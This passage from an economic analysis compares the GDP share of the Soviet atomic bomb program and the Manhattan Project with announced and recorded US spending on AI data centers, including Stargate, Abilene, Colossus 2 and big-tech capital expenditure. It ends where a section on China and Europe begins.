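The two methods give estimates of 0.4 to 0.9 percent of GNP a year for the Soviet program up to the first test. The Manhattan Project averaged about 0.25 percent of GDP from 1943 to 1946, so the Soviet burden was perhaps two to four times as heavy. The American peak of 0.42 percent can't be compared with a Soviet peak, because none of these figures isolates the Soviet program's most expensive year.

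The Soviet program also employed a larger share of the population than the Manhattan Project did, a comparison that doesn't depend on prices. In the early 1950s the project's own factories and institutes employed 145,000 people, according to Artemov. Another 260,000 prisoners, military builders and hired workers belonged to the interior ministry's construction organization that built the sites. Together they were about 0.22 percent of a Soviet population of roughly 180 million, while the Manhattan Project's peak workforce was about 0.09 percent of the American population. Part of the difference arises because the Soviet count dates from the expansion after the first test, and part probably because Soviet builders had so little machinery.

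The Soviet count leaves out another 190,000 people who worked in uranium mines and ore mills in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Eastern Europe supplied 80 percent of the project's raw uranium, and many of its miners were prisoners of war, deportees or political prisoners. Fomin notes that one Western estimate of Soviet reparations includes the value of uranium taken to the USSR. Other countries therefore bore some of the bomb's real cost, which is left out when the cost is measured as a share of Soviet output.

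### Command over resources

In the postwar Soviet economy, a ministry with roubles to spend still needed an allocation of goods such as cement, and building materials were scarce. By Fomin's figures, cement production in 1945 was less than a third of its prewar level and brick production little more than a quarter. The project's 3 percent share of investment may therefore understate what it took from other builders.

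The Special Committee, which Stalin set up in August 1945 under his deputy Lavrentiy Beria, made sure the project got its allocations. It answered only to Stalin and could give orders to any part of the government, and no other party or state body could interfere in its work. Planners automatically included the project's requests for metal, fuel, electricity and building materials in the national distribution plans, and nobody could cancel an allocation until the project had received all of it. A red stripe across the page marked the project's orders, and suppliers knew they might be punished for failing to fill them. They had to meet the project's targets however badly other parts of the economy were supplied.

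In September 1948, for example, the project's managers proposed to take over a car factory under construction in Novosibirsk, Siberia, and use the site for another uranium metal plant. The Ministry of the Automobile and Tractor Industry had already spent 60 million roubles on the factory. According to Artemov, nobody told the ministry about the proposal until the government ordered it to hand over the site and all its buildings within a month. Western Siberia was short of electricity, so the same decree required the supply agency and the power ministry to give the new plant as much as it needed. Both did so on time. If the Ministry of the Automobile and Tractor Industry got no compensation, 60 million roubles of the uranium plant's cost stayed in the car industry's accounts.

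The Committee's powers had some practical limits. Several of its members, including Beria and the chief economic planner Nikolai Voznesensky, were also responsible for the rest of the economy, and Artemov argues that this made them hold down requests. His main evidence is a complaint by Avraami Zavenyagin, one of the project's senior managers, at a Communist Party meeting in July 1953. When the managers asked for new construction, Zavenyagin said, Beria told them they were spending too much and should keep within the five-year plan.

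Beria was under arrest by then and his former colleagues were denouncing him, so Zavenyagin had reason to exaggerate. But Harrison mentions an independent sign that the project had to compete for resources. Mikhail Pervukhin, the chemical industry minister and another leader of the project, fought Voznesensky after the war for more resources for uranium. Still, the limits were loose, since the government raised the plan for 1950–1954 by more than a third within a year and then overspent it.

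### What following the American design saved

Soviet spies gave the project a lot of information about the American bomb. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa objected to relying on it because he thought a country that copied its rivals would never catch up with them. Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, believed that an independent path would raise the risk of failure and delay the bomb indefinitely. Stalin sided with Beria and Kurchatov, and the designers modeled their bomb on the American one.

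This made the first Soviet bomb more likely to work and probably brought it forward by some years. It can't have saved much of the money, because Los Alamos and research elsewhere accounted for only about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. A country that got all of that work free would still have had to pay for the mines, reactors and separation plants.

Copying could have saved Soviet leaders far more if they had used it to choose a single way of making bomb material, since hedging between methods accounted for up to half of American spending. According to Artemov, they knew the Americans had used several technologies and chose to hedge too, planning one plant for plutonium, one for gaseous diffusion and one for electromagnetic separation. Planners expected the three to cost about the same to build but could not tell which would be cheapest to run.

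Neither uranium plant was ready to contribute to the first bomb, which used plutonium. The state had invested billions of roubles in the diffusion plant, but in September 1949, a month after the test, the plant still could not produce uranium of the required grade. It exceeded its planned output by the end of 1950. The electromagnetic plant opened at about the same time but was much less efficient than diffusion, so the government closed it and gave its buildings to a bomb factory. If the three plants cost about the same, roughly two thirds of what the state had spent on them by 1949 went to methods that the first bomb did not use.

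Espionage also could not replace industrial skill. The plutonium reactors needed extremely pure graphite, but the Moscow factory assigned to make it at first concluded that the required purity was impossible and delivered material that was not good enough. Soviet engineers developed the diffusion process themselves. Two large factories competed to build the machines for it, and by 1952 designers had created more than 40 models, 17 of which went into production.

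One of the larger savings came from departing from the American design. Soviet designers combined plutonium with enriched uranium in one core for the bombs they produced in quantity. According to Artemov, this yielded one and a half times as many bombs from the same amount of material.

### The argument that cost would stop nobody

In 1946, some American strategists argued that cost would not prevent any serious country from building the bomb. They considered $2 billion a small price for such a weapon, and pointed out that the United States had paid wartime prices and put speed ahead of economy. They thought a second country could choose one process and ignore the others. Working only from the Smyth Report, the US government's published account of the project, it might match American production for less than half the cost.

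In February 1947, J. H. Rush wrote in a newspaper report, *Atomic Energy*, that other nations could by then make bombs for an initial outlay of no more than $500 million. Rush had worked at Oak Ridge during the war and was then secretary of the Federation of American Scientists. He said that a way of producing plutonium had made some of the costlier methods unnecessary, and that it would be unwise to expect the expense to stop other nations.

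Rush's conclusion was right, but his cost estimate was too low, at least for the Soviet Union. At the exchange rates above, his $500 million was between 2.7 and 4.5 billion roubles, or about 0.15 to 0.26 percent of Soviet GNP a year over four years. The reconstructed share is well above that. Rush assumed that a country would build only one kind of plant, but Soviet leaders built three kinds and were preparing to produce bombs in quantity.

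The Soviet Union could afford the bomb program despite its war losses. The war had destroyed about a quarter of the country's fixed capital, by Fomin's figures, and direct property losses came to about one and a half times the GNP of 1940. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, stresses that the Soviet industrial base was also weaker than the American one. But even the highest estimate for the program in the years before the first test, 0.9 percent of GNP, is far below the 17 percent that defense as a whole took in 1940.

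This is good evidence that a large but poor economy could bear the cost of a bomb program, but weaker evidence on whether anyone but a state could have run one. The Special Committee took factories by decree, drafted its managers and used prisoners for construction, and no private company could have bought those powers. Rockets and military electronics were also high Soviet priorities in the early 1950s, but Artemov writes that they received only some of the bomb project's privileges because the economy could not have supported many projects on such terms.

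## Announced plans for Stargate and other AI clusters

On January 21, 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a plan to invest $500 billion over four years and to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". Stargate's share of output is therefore based on its founders' stated plans, unlike the bomb programs' shares, which are based mostly on records of what governments did.

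Four investors provided Stargate's initial equity. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility, and its head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. OpenAI took operational responsibility. The other two were the cloud computing company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. Arm, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia joined as technology partners. The US government did not provide funding, though Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the new sites.

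The wording allowed for a smaller project. OpenAI wrote that Stargate "intends to invest" the $500 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported the sum as a goal. OpenAI also wrote that it would "begin deploying" $100 billion immediately, which could mean spending only a small part of it in the first year.

### A planned average beside a recorded peak

Stargate's planned $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year. That is 0.41 percent of US GDP of about $30.5 trillion, almost the same as the Manhattan Project's 0.42 percent in 1944.

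The match is between Stargate's planned four-year average and the Manhattan Project's recorded spending in its peak year, so it is a poor guide to their relative size. Stargate looks larger when the averages are compared, with a planned average about 1.7 times the Manhattan Project's, which was about 0.25 percent of national output. The ratio is the same for the cumulative shares, which are 1.64 percent for Stargate and 0.98 percent for the Manhattan Project.

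Most of Stargate's sites should reach full size only at the end of 2028, which suggests that spending will be concentrated in the later years. If half the money were spent in 2028 and GDP grew by 5 percent a year until then, spending would peak that year at about 0.7 percent of GDP.

All of this assumes that the partners spend what they announced. The Manhattan Project cost nine times its original estimate, and Stargate could cost more or less than announced.

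### The cost of the Abilene cluster

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, is the best example of what a single cluster costs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion for eight buildings, or $3.9 billion each. The estimate assumes 824 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other equipment bring the site's total to about 1.2 gigawatts. Its chips have the computing power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

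Neither Oracle, which owns the chips, nor OpenAI, which uses them, has published a breakdown of Abilene's cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses a general figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Applied to Abilene, that split gives about $21 billion for chips, servers and networking, and about $10 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

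The $31.2 billion is a power estimate converted into dollars. It works out at about $38 million per megawatt, as do Epoch AI's costs for Amazon's New Carlisle site and for a Huawei site in China that uses quite different chips. When Epoch AI cut Abilene's projected power from 843 to 824 megawatts in October 2026, the projected cost fell from $31.9 billion to $31.2 billion, according to *AI data centers updates*, its log of changes to the data. The figure therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but it can't be used to tell whether Oracle paid more or less than the going rate.

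On that estimate, Abilene cost 0.10 percent of one year's GDP. Capacity costing about $23 billion, or just under 0.08 percent of GDP, opened in 2026, by Epoch AI's dates. That is less than a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak-year share, although Abilene is one of the three largest AI data centers in the world. Matching the peak share would take about $128 billion in a single year, enough to pay for four data centers at Abilene's cost.

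### What stands in December 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven US sites, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. The next table combines that list with later reports. Capacity is total facility power, including cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Latest reported state | Full size expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Running; six to eight of eight buildings | Late 2026 |
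| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | First racks of chips due around the end of 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction (September) | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Steel frame and roof on first building (March) | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations (February) | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations (March) | Late 2028 |
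| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared (February) | Unknown |

The seven sites add up to about 9.6 gigawatts, of which at most an eighth was running by late November.

It is slightly uncertain whether even the Abilene campus is finished. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, but it assumes they took as long to finish as an earlier building. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20. In March, the company had expected to finish by the middle of the year.

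In its April report, Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as probably operational and estimated the site's running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, but a building can look finished from above well before it does any computing. Oracle then stated that only 200 megawatts were in operation, which fits two buildings. A later version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* halves the estimate to 0.3 gigawatts.

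OpenAI and Oracle have dropped a planned expansion of the Abilene campus to about 2 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) describes failed financing talks and a winter storm that knocked out liquid cooling in several buildings. It also cites a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a new generation of chips, so OpenAI would have been installing older ones. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up an adjacent 900-megawatt project with Crusoe, the company that built the campus.

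OpenAI has announced much larger sites that are not on Epoch AI's list. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, reports a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, describes a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, which will own the campus, plans a $33 billion power plant for it. The power plant alone would cost more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Abilene. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should run through 2032.

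A signed lease is stronger evidence than a press release that a site will be used, but the Ohio deal provides for OpenAI cancelling its lease. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if that happens and nobody else wants the site. If SB Energy then has to sell, Nvidia would make up any loss in value, up to $105 billion.

None of the partners has published total spending on Stargate. Abilene's estimated $31.2 billion is about 6 percent of the announced $500 billion, while spending at an even pace would have reached roughly $230 billion by the start of December 2026. Spending at the other six sites is probably not enough to close that gap. Hardware makes up about two thirds of a data center's cost and is installed last, so a site with only foundations has used a small part of its budget. Large advance payments for chips could narrow the gap, but there is no public record of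 them.

Oracle's statement that its OpenAI contract is "fully funded" means that Oracle has arranged the financing to build what it promised, including 4.5 gigawatts beyond the first Abilene site. It doesn't mean that Oracle has spent the money or that OpenAI has paid for the computing.

### OpenAI's compute budget

Stargate is part of a larger spending plan that OpenAI increased during 2026. The table shows the average annual spending under each total from 2026 to 2030 as a share of today's GDP.

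| Reported | Total to 2030 | Described as | Average per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Compute | $120 billion | 0.39% |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Compute | $150 billion | 0.49% |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure | $171 billion | 0.56% |

The February figure of $600 billion was OpenAI's own public target. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, covered the increase to $750 billion. The $856 billion figure comes from a company presentation that the Financial Times saw, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that it may cover more kinds of spending than the February target did. The presentation also dates from July, the month the $750 billion figure appeared, so the increase from $750 billion to $856 billion may reflect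 a wider definition rather than a change of plan.

These sums include payments to other companies for the use of their machines, so they aren't capital expenditure, and some of the machines may be abroad. They are also much larger than OpenAI's current cash burn. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives a figure for the year that is about a quarter of the $171 billion average, although cash burn excludes spending covered by revenue.

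OpenAI has not said how much of its $856 billion budget is for Stargate. The overlap is probably large, because all seven Stargate sites serve OpenAI's workloads while Oracle or SoftBank owns the hardware. The owners plan to spend Stargate's $500 billion on building, and OpenAI's budget includes the fees that repay them with interest and profit. Adding the two figures to get nearly $1.4 trillion would count many of the same chips twice.

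The two plans don't fully overlap. OpenAI also buys computing from Microsoft and from CoreWeave, a cloud company whose contracts with OpenAI are worth up to $22.4 billion. Most payments on a 20-year lease fall after 2030, so the budget to that year covers only part of the cost of the leased sites.

### How one gigawatt becomes several

Adding chip contracts to data center plans can also count the same capacity twice. According to UDN's *OpenAI營收踩煞車！AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈*, a report from December 2026, OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to suppliers of chips and computing through 2030. Its agreements cover 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, 10 gigawatts of accelerators developed with Broadcom and 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, for a total of 21 gigawatts. The seven Stargate sites, Georgia and Ohio add up to about 23 gigawatts of announced data center capacity. Adding the two totals gives 44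 gigawatts, but much of the data center capacity is presumably meant to house these chips.

Some of the announced projects also existed before they were given the Stargate name. Land clearing at Abilene began by the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event in January 2025. DataCenter Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* identified the first Texas site as probably an Oracle project already underway. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, which brought the total, including projects with CoreWeave, to 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. The $500 billion was therefore not all new investment caused by the January announcement.

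Reports also sometimes fail to distinguish planned capacity from running capacity. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) describes Abilene as operational and able to deliver 5.5 gigawatts, but that figure seems to be a planned total for several sites. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had one working building, with 103 megawatts of IT power, the week the article was published.

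At Abilene's cost of about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power, the seven sites would cost about $250 billion, half of the $500 billion the partners announced. Newer chips may cost more per gigawatt, or the announced total may include power plants and further sites. The 3.2-gigawatt Georgia campus would cost over $80 billion at Abilene's rate, so the reported $30 billion probably leaves out the chips.

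Companies also have ordinary reasons to announce a high number. OpenAI's January 2025 post ended with an invitation to companies that supply land, power, construction and equipment, and a $500 billion customer is more attractive to them than a $50 billion one. This incentive isn't evidence of bad faith. Several of the sites are real and OpenAI's budget has grown since, so the announcement was a fair guide to intention and to the order of magnitude, though a poor one to how much the partners would spend in any given year.

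### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking from the end of November 2026, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Elon Musk's company xAI started the project, which now belongs to SpaceX. At Abilene's cost per megawatt, that capacity would cost about $47 billion, or 0.15 percent of GDP. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the site will reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, at a cumulative cost of $58.0 billion. That would be 0.19 percent of GDP, about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's share.

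Its builders began clearing land in February 2025 and had about 239 megawatts running by October, faster than at Abilene, where the first building took 16 months. Most of the remaining capacity opened in 2026, so spending on the site that year was roughly 0.12 percent of GDP, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

It is less clear how much of the site is working. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle. Epoch AI also cautions that such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the site is now connected to the grid of the federal utility that powered Oak Ridge. Musk says the connection will supply almost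 a gigawatt, about three times what Oak Ridge could draw. The utility has not confirmed that figure, and Skidmore notes that some of the company's hardware in the area may be installed but unpowered.

Musk's SpaceX wants to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX's AI expansion faces a major electricity challenge*. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers the schedule achievable, but describes a rise from about 3 gigawatts to more than 10, which could mean adding only 7. If these figures refer to IT power, adding 7 to 10 gigawatts would cost $265 billion to $380 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt, or 0.9 to 1.2 percent of GDP. SpaceX would then spend two to three times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP in a single year. The $380 billion figure is about eight times the estimated cost of what has been built so far at Colossus 2.

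### The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024, as work was starting at Abilene, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on where AI was heading. He assumed the largest training clusters would keep growing tenfold every two years and projected a cluster costing more than $1 trillion around 2030. That would be 3.3 percent of today's GDP. He offered the figures as rough calculations, the first of which can now be checked.

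| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Largest comparable site or plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 1 million H100s, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | Colossus 2: equal to 1.5 million H100s, 1.2 GW of IT power, about $47 billion |
| 2028 | About 10 million H100s, 10 GW, hundreds of billions | Stargate New Mexico: equal to 5.1 million H100s, 2.2 GW in total, about $66 billion |
| 2030 | About 100 million H100s, 100 GW, over $1 trillion | OpenAI's Ohio campus: 10 GW, due in 2032 |

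Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was very accurate, but he meant clusters for training. Three companies share Colossus 2, so no single training run is likely to use all of it.

The plans for 2028 fall short of his forecast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects about half the computing power he expected, using less than a quarter of the electricity. At Abilene's rate, the site would cost well under $100 billion. Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so computing power can keep growing quickly while cost grows more slowly. A plan announced in 2027 could still close some of the gap, but probably not much, because Abilene took about two and a half years to go from land clearing to near completion.

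The Ohio campus would reach 10 gigawatts about four years later than Aschenbrenner expected. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, it would cost about $260 billion, and the power plant and transmission lines would bring the total to nearly $300 billion. That total is just under 1 percent of today's GDP, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's cumulative share, but OpenAI and its partners would spend it over about six years, at an average of 0.16 percent of GDP a year.

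## Statistics on actual AI data center investment

Company accounts and national statistics record money already spent, so they are a firmer basis for a cost share than announcements. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of about 2.2 percent of US GDP in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate from national statistics was about 0.8 percent for the first quarter. The company figure covers all capital expenditure worldwide, but the national figure covers only AI investment in the United States.

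### Capital expenditure at four companies

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their first-quarter results, their plans for 2026 totaled about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The plans have changed little since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts them at more than $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October.

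The companies have already spent most of this money. By Fitzgerald's count, they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter and over $515 billion in the first nine months. To reach their targets, they need to spend $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third.

GDP has also grown, from $30.8 trillion in 2025 to an annual rate of $32.5 trillion by the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before inflation adjustment, which implies GDP of about $33.0 trillion in the third quarter. The Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP is worth about $138 billion at that level, up from $128 billion at 2025 output.

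Each of the four companies now plans to spend about that much or more. If GDP for 2026 comes to about $32.7 trillion, Amazon's $220 billion is 0.67 percent of it, Alphabet's $195–205 billion is 0.61 percent, Microsoft's $170 billion is 0.52 percent, and Meta's $135–145 billion is about 0.43 percent.

SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The 2027 plan would be about 0.8 percent of GDP, though investment would have to roughly triple in one year.

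The four companies also expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the big cloud companies to spend about 3 percent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 0.3 percent in 2019.

### What company totals include and leave out

Capital expenditure includes much that has nothing to do with AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and logistics. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on the company's books. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in capital expenditure.

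Company totals also include land, which national investment statistics exclude because buying land produces nothing new. The $700 million that Amazon paid for its Virginia tract therefore raised its capital expenditure but not US investment.

Leases are harder to handle. Under a finance lease, a long contract that accountants treat much like a purchase, the tenant records the leased building or equipment as its own. The landlord has also paid for it, so adding the two companies' spending counts it twice. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and finds over $515 billion in spending over nine months. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* counts only purchases of property and equipment, and gets $496.7 billion for the same period. Leases probably explain most of the gap.

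An ordinary lease creates the opposite problem. Only the landlord reports capital expenditure, so a total for the four tenants excludes the site. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Its partners will pay the other $33 billion or so. Soto and colleagues warn that as the companies lease more, their reported spending could increasingly understate AI investment.

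Future commitments don't belong in the total either. According to Fitzgerald, at the end of September Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases and had $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that had not yet begun. Together, these are more than five times its planned capital expenditure for the year, but Alphabet will spend most of the money in later years, and some of it will pay for energy and inventory.

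National statistics avoid the double counting because they record a building or server once, whoever owns it.

### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

No line in the US national accounts covers AI, so Epoch AI builds its estimate from three parts.

The largest is business investment in computers and related equipment, which includes servers with AI chips. In the first quarter of 2026 this ran at an annual rate of $384 billion, or 1.21 percent of GDP, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment* series. Some of it paid for ordinary office computers, so Epoch AI counts only the part above the 2015–2022 trend. A straight line fitted to the annual shares for those years reaches about 0.66 percent by early 2026, which leaves about 0.55 percent of GDP for AI.

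Data center construction comes from the Census Bureau's monthly survey of builders. It covers the building shells but not the servers inside.

No official series is suitable for estimating spending on networking equipment, because the one for communications equipment also includes telephone and office networks. Juniewicz instead starts from the revenue of Arista, which sells the switches that pass data between servers. Market researchers estimate that Arista has 19 percent of worldwide sales of the main type of data center switch, so its revenue implies a market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. Juniewicz assumes the US accounts for 70 percent of that, which is about $25 billion, or 0.08 percent of GDP. She then adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which are a different type.

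Together the three parts made up about 0.8 percent of GDP. If networking was close to 0.1 percent, construction must have been about 0.15 percent.

The trend line is the weakest part of the method. Computer investment was 0.54 percent of GDP in 2023 and 0.61 percent in 2024, both below the trend line, so the method would put AI server investment at zero in those years. Yet Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Companies were probably buying fewer computers of other kinds at the time, a possibility that Epoch AI acknowledges. Using the 2023 share instead of the trend line as the baseline would raise the estimate for early 2026 from 0.8 to about 0.9 percent.

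Some evidence also supports the method. Since mid-2023, computer investment has closely followed US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers. Other Federal Reserve economists had earlier checked the official series against records of individual data center projects.

The share has risen since the first quarter. Computer investment above trend reached about 0.59 percent of GDP in the second quarter. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that data center construction ran at an annual rate of $105.19 billion in October, which is about 0.32 percent of GDP. Adding 0.1 percent for networking gives a total of about 1 percent. However, the parts come from different months, and the construction series can change sharply from month to month, as in October, when it rose 8 percent.

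Construction spending also provides a rough check on total investment. Axios (2026) reports estimates that shells make up about 20 percent of a data center's cost. At that share, $105 billion of construction would imply about $525 billion of investment, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Epoch AI's figures put everything except the computing hardware at about a third of the cost, which would imply investment of about 1 percent of GDP. Both results may be somewhat high for today's spending, because builders finish the shells before owners install the equipment.

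### Shares by year

The table compares these measures with the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. Fitzgerald's comparison of the latest quarter with 2024 implies that the four companies spent about $250 billion that year. The 2025 figure in the last row is a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's method, using about 0.23 percent for computers above trend, 0.15 percent for construction and 0.08 percent for networking.

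| Measure | Where | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project, 1944 (reference)** | US | Whole program | **0.42%** | **0.42%** | **0.42%** |
| Four companies' capital expenditure | Worldwide | AI and non-AI | 0.85% | 1.3% | 2.2% (part actual, part plan) |
| Computer investment | US | AI and non-AI | 0.61% | 0.88% | 1.23% (first half) |
| Data center construction | US | AI and non-AI, shells only | – | 0.17% (October) | 0.32% (October) |
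| Epoch AI's method | US | AI only | – | about 0.45% | 0.8% (first quarter) |

By the narrowest measure of the whole buildout, American AI investment passed the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of national output in 2025 and was about twice that share by early 2026.

About half of the gap between the company figures and Epoch AI's comes from spending outside the United States. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts first-quarter capital expenditure by the four companies and Oracle at about $150 billion, or 1.9 percent of that quarter's GDP. If 70 percent of it was in the United States, their American spending was 1.3 percent of GDP. Warehouses, land and ordinary cloud computing probably explain much of the remaining difference from Epoch AI's 0.8 percent.

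Part of the gap may exist because the official statistics miss some data center investment. Klein thinks this is possible, and *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, an earlier article in his newsletter, The Overshoot, also suggests it. The article estimates that data center investment above the earlier trend added 0.2 to 0.3 percent to GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

### Imported chips and economic growth

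GDP measures what a country produces, but much of the equipment in American data centers comes from abroad. If a company imports $1 billion of servers, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Investment as a share of GDP therefore includes some spending that is not part of GDP. It is still the right ratio for measuring burden, since the country has to pay for imported chips as well as domestic ones.

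Imports matter much more for estimates of how much AI has raised economic growth. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that computer investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, while rising imports of AI chips and similar goods held back GDP growth. Soto and colleagues subtract imports and find that they offset much of the direct boost from AI investment in some quarters.

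A contribution to growth also measures something different from a share of GDP. It is roughly the category's share multiplied by its growth rate:

contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of GDP × growth of the category

A spending category that makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows 25 percent in a year adds about 1 percentage point to GDP growth, which can be most of the total when the economy is growing slowly.

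In a widely quoted calculation, the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4 percent of GDP. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent without this investment. The 92 percent is a share of growth in a weak half-year, so it is a poor measure of AI's share of the economy. Furman's category also includes all business software, much of which has no connection with AI.

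Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. He guessed this might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

The share of GDP invested in computers can rise even as the increase in that investment falls relative to GDP growth. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the increase in computer investment equaled 13 percent of the increase in GDP, before adjusting for inflation or imports. In the second quarter of 2026 it equaled only 4 percent, yet computer investment rose from 1.21 to 1.25 percent of GDP. The share of GDP is the appropriate measure for comparing AI with the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent.

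### Railways, telecommunications and housing

The private investment booms in telecommunications and housing both took a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project did. Slok puts the telecommunications peak at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, near the low end of the range in Forbes Croatia, and the housing peak at 6.6 percent in 2005.

American businesses' spending on computers during the dot-com boom peaked at 1.05 percent of GDP in the spring of 1999, according to the same official series that Epoch AI uses. It did not exceed that level again until the first quarter of 2026. In the Financial Times, Nangle puts AI investment at about 1 percent of GDP, roughly half the share that the dot-com boom reached and similar to that of the shale oil and gas boom of the mid-2010s.

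Railways are harder to measure because official GDP figures don't go back to the nineteenth century, so historians have to reconstruct both the spending and the output. One often-repeated estimate puts US railroad building at about 6 percent of GDP around 1870. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects AI to overtake the railway boom as the biggest infrastructure project in US history. With AI at 2 percent of GDP, both claims can't be right if they refer to shares in a single year. TS Lombard may be comparing the totals in some other way.

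The railroads received public help, including land grants and loans, but private companies built and owned most of the lines. Investment in railways, telephone networks and houses each reached 1 percent of GDP or more without needing a state program to direct it.

These examples are weaker evidence about a single large project, because thousands of firms or millions of home buyers shared the spending. One technology company's budget is a closer comparison, though spending on a single cluster has not yet reached 0.4 percent of GDP.

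### China and Europe

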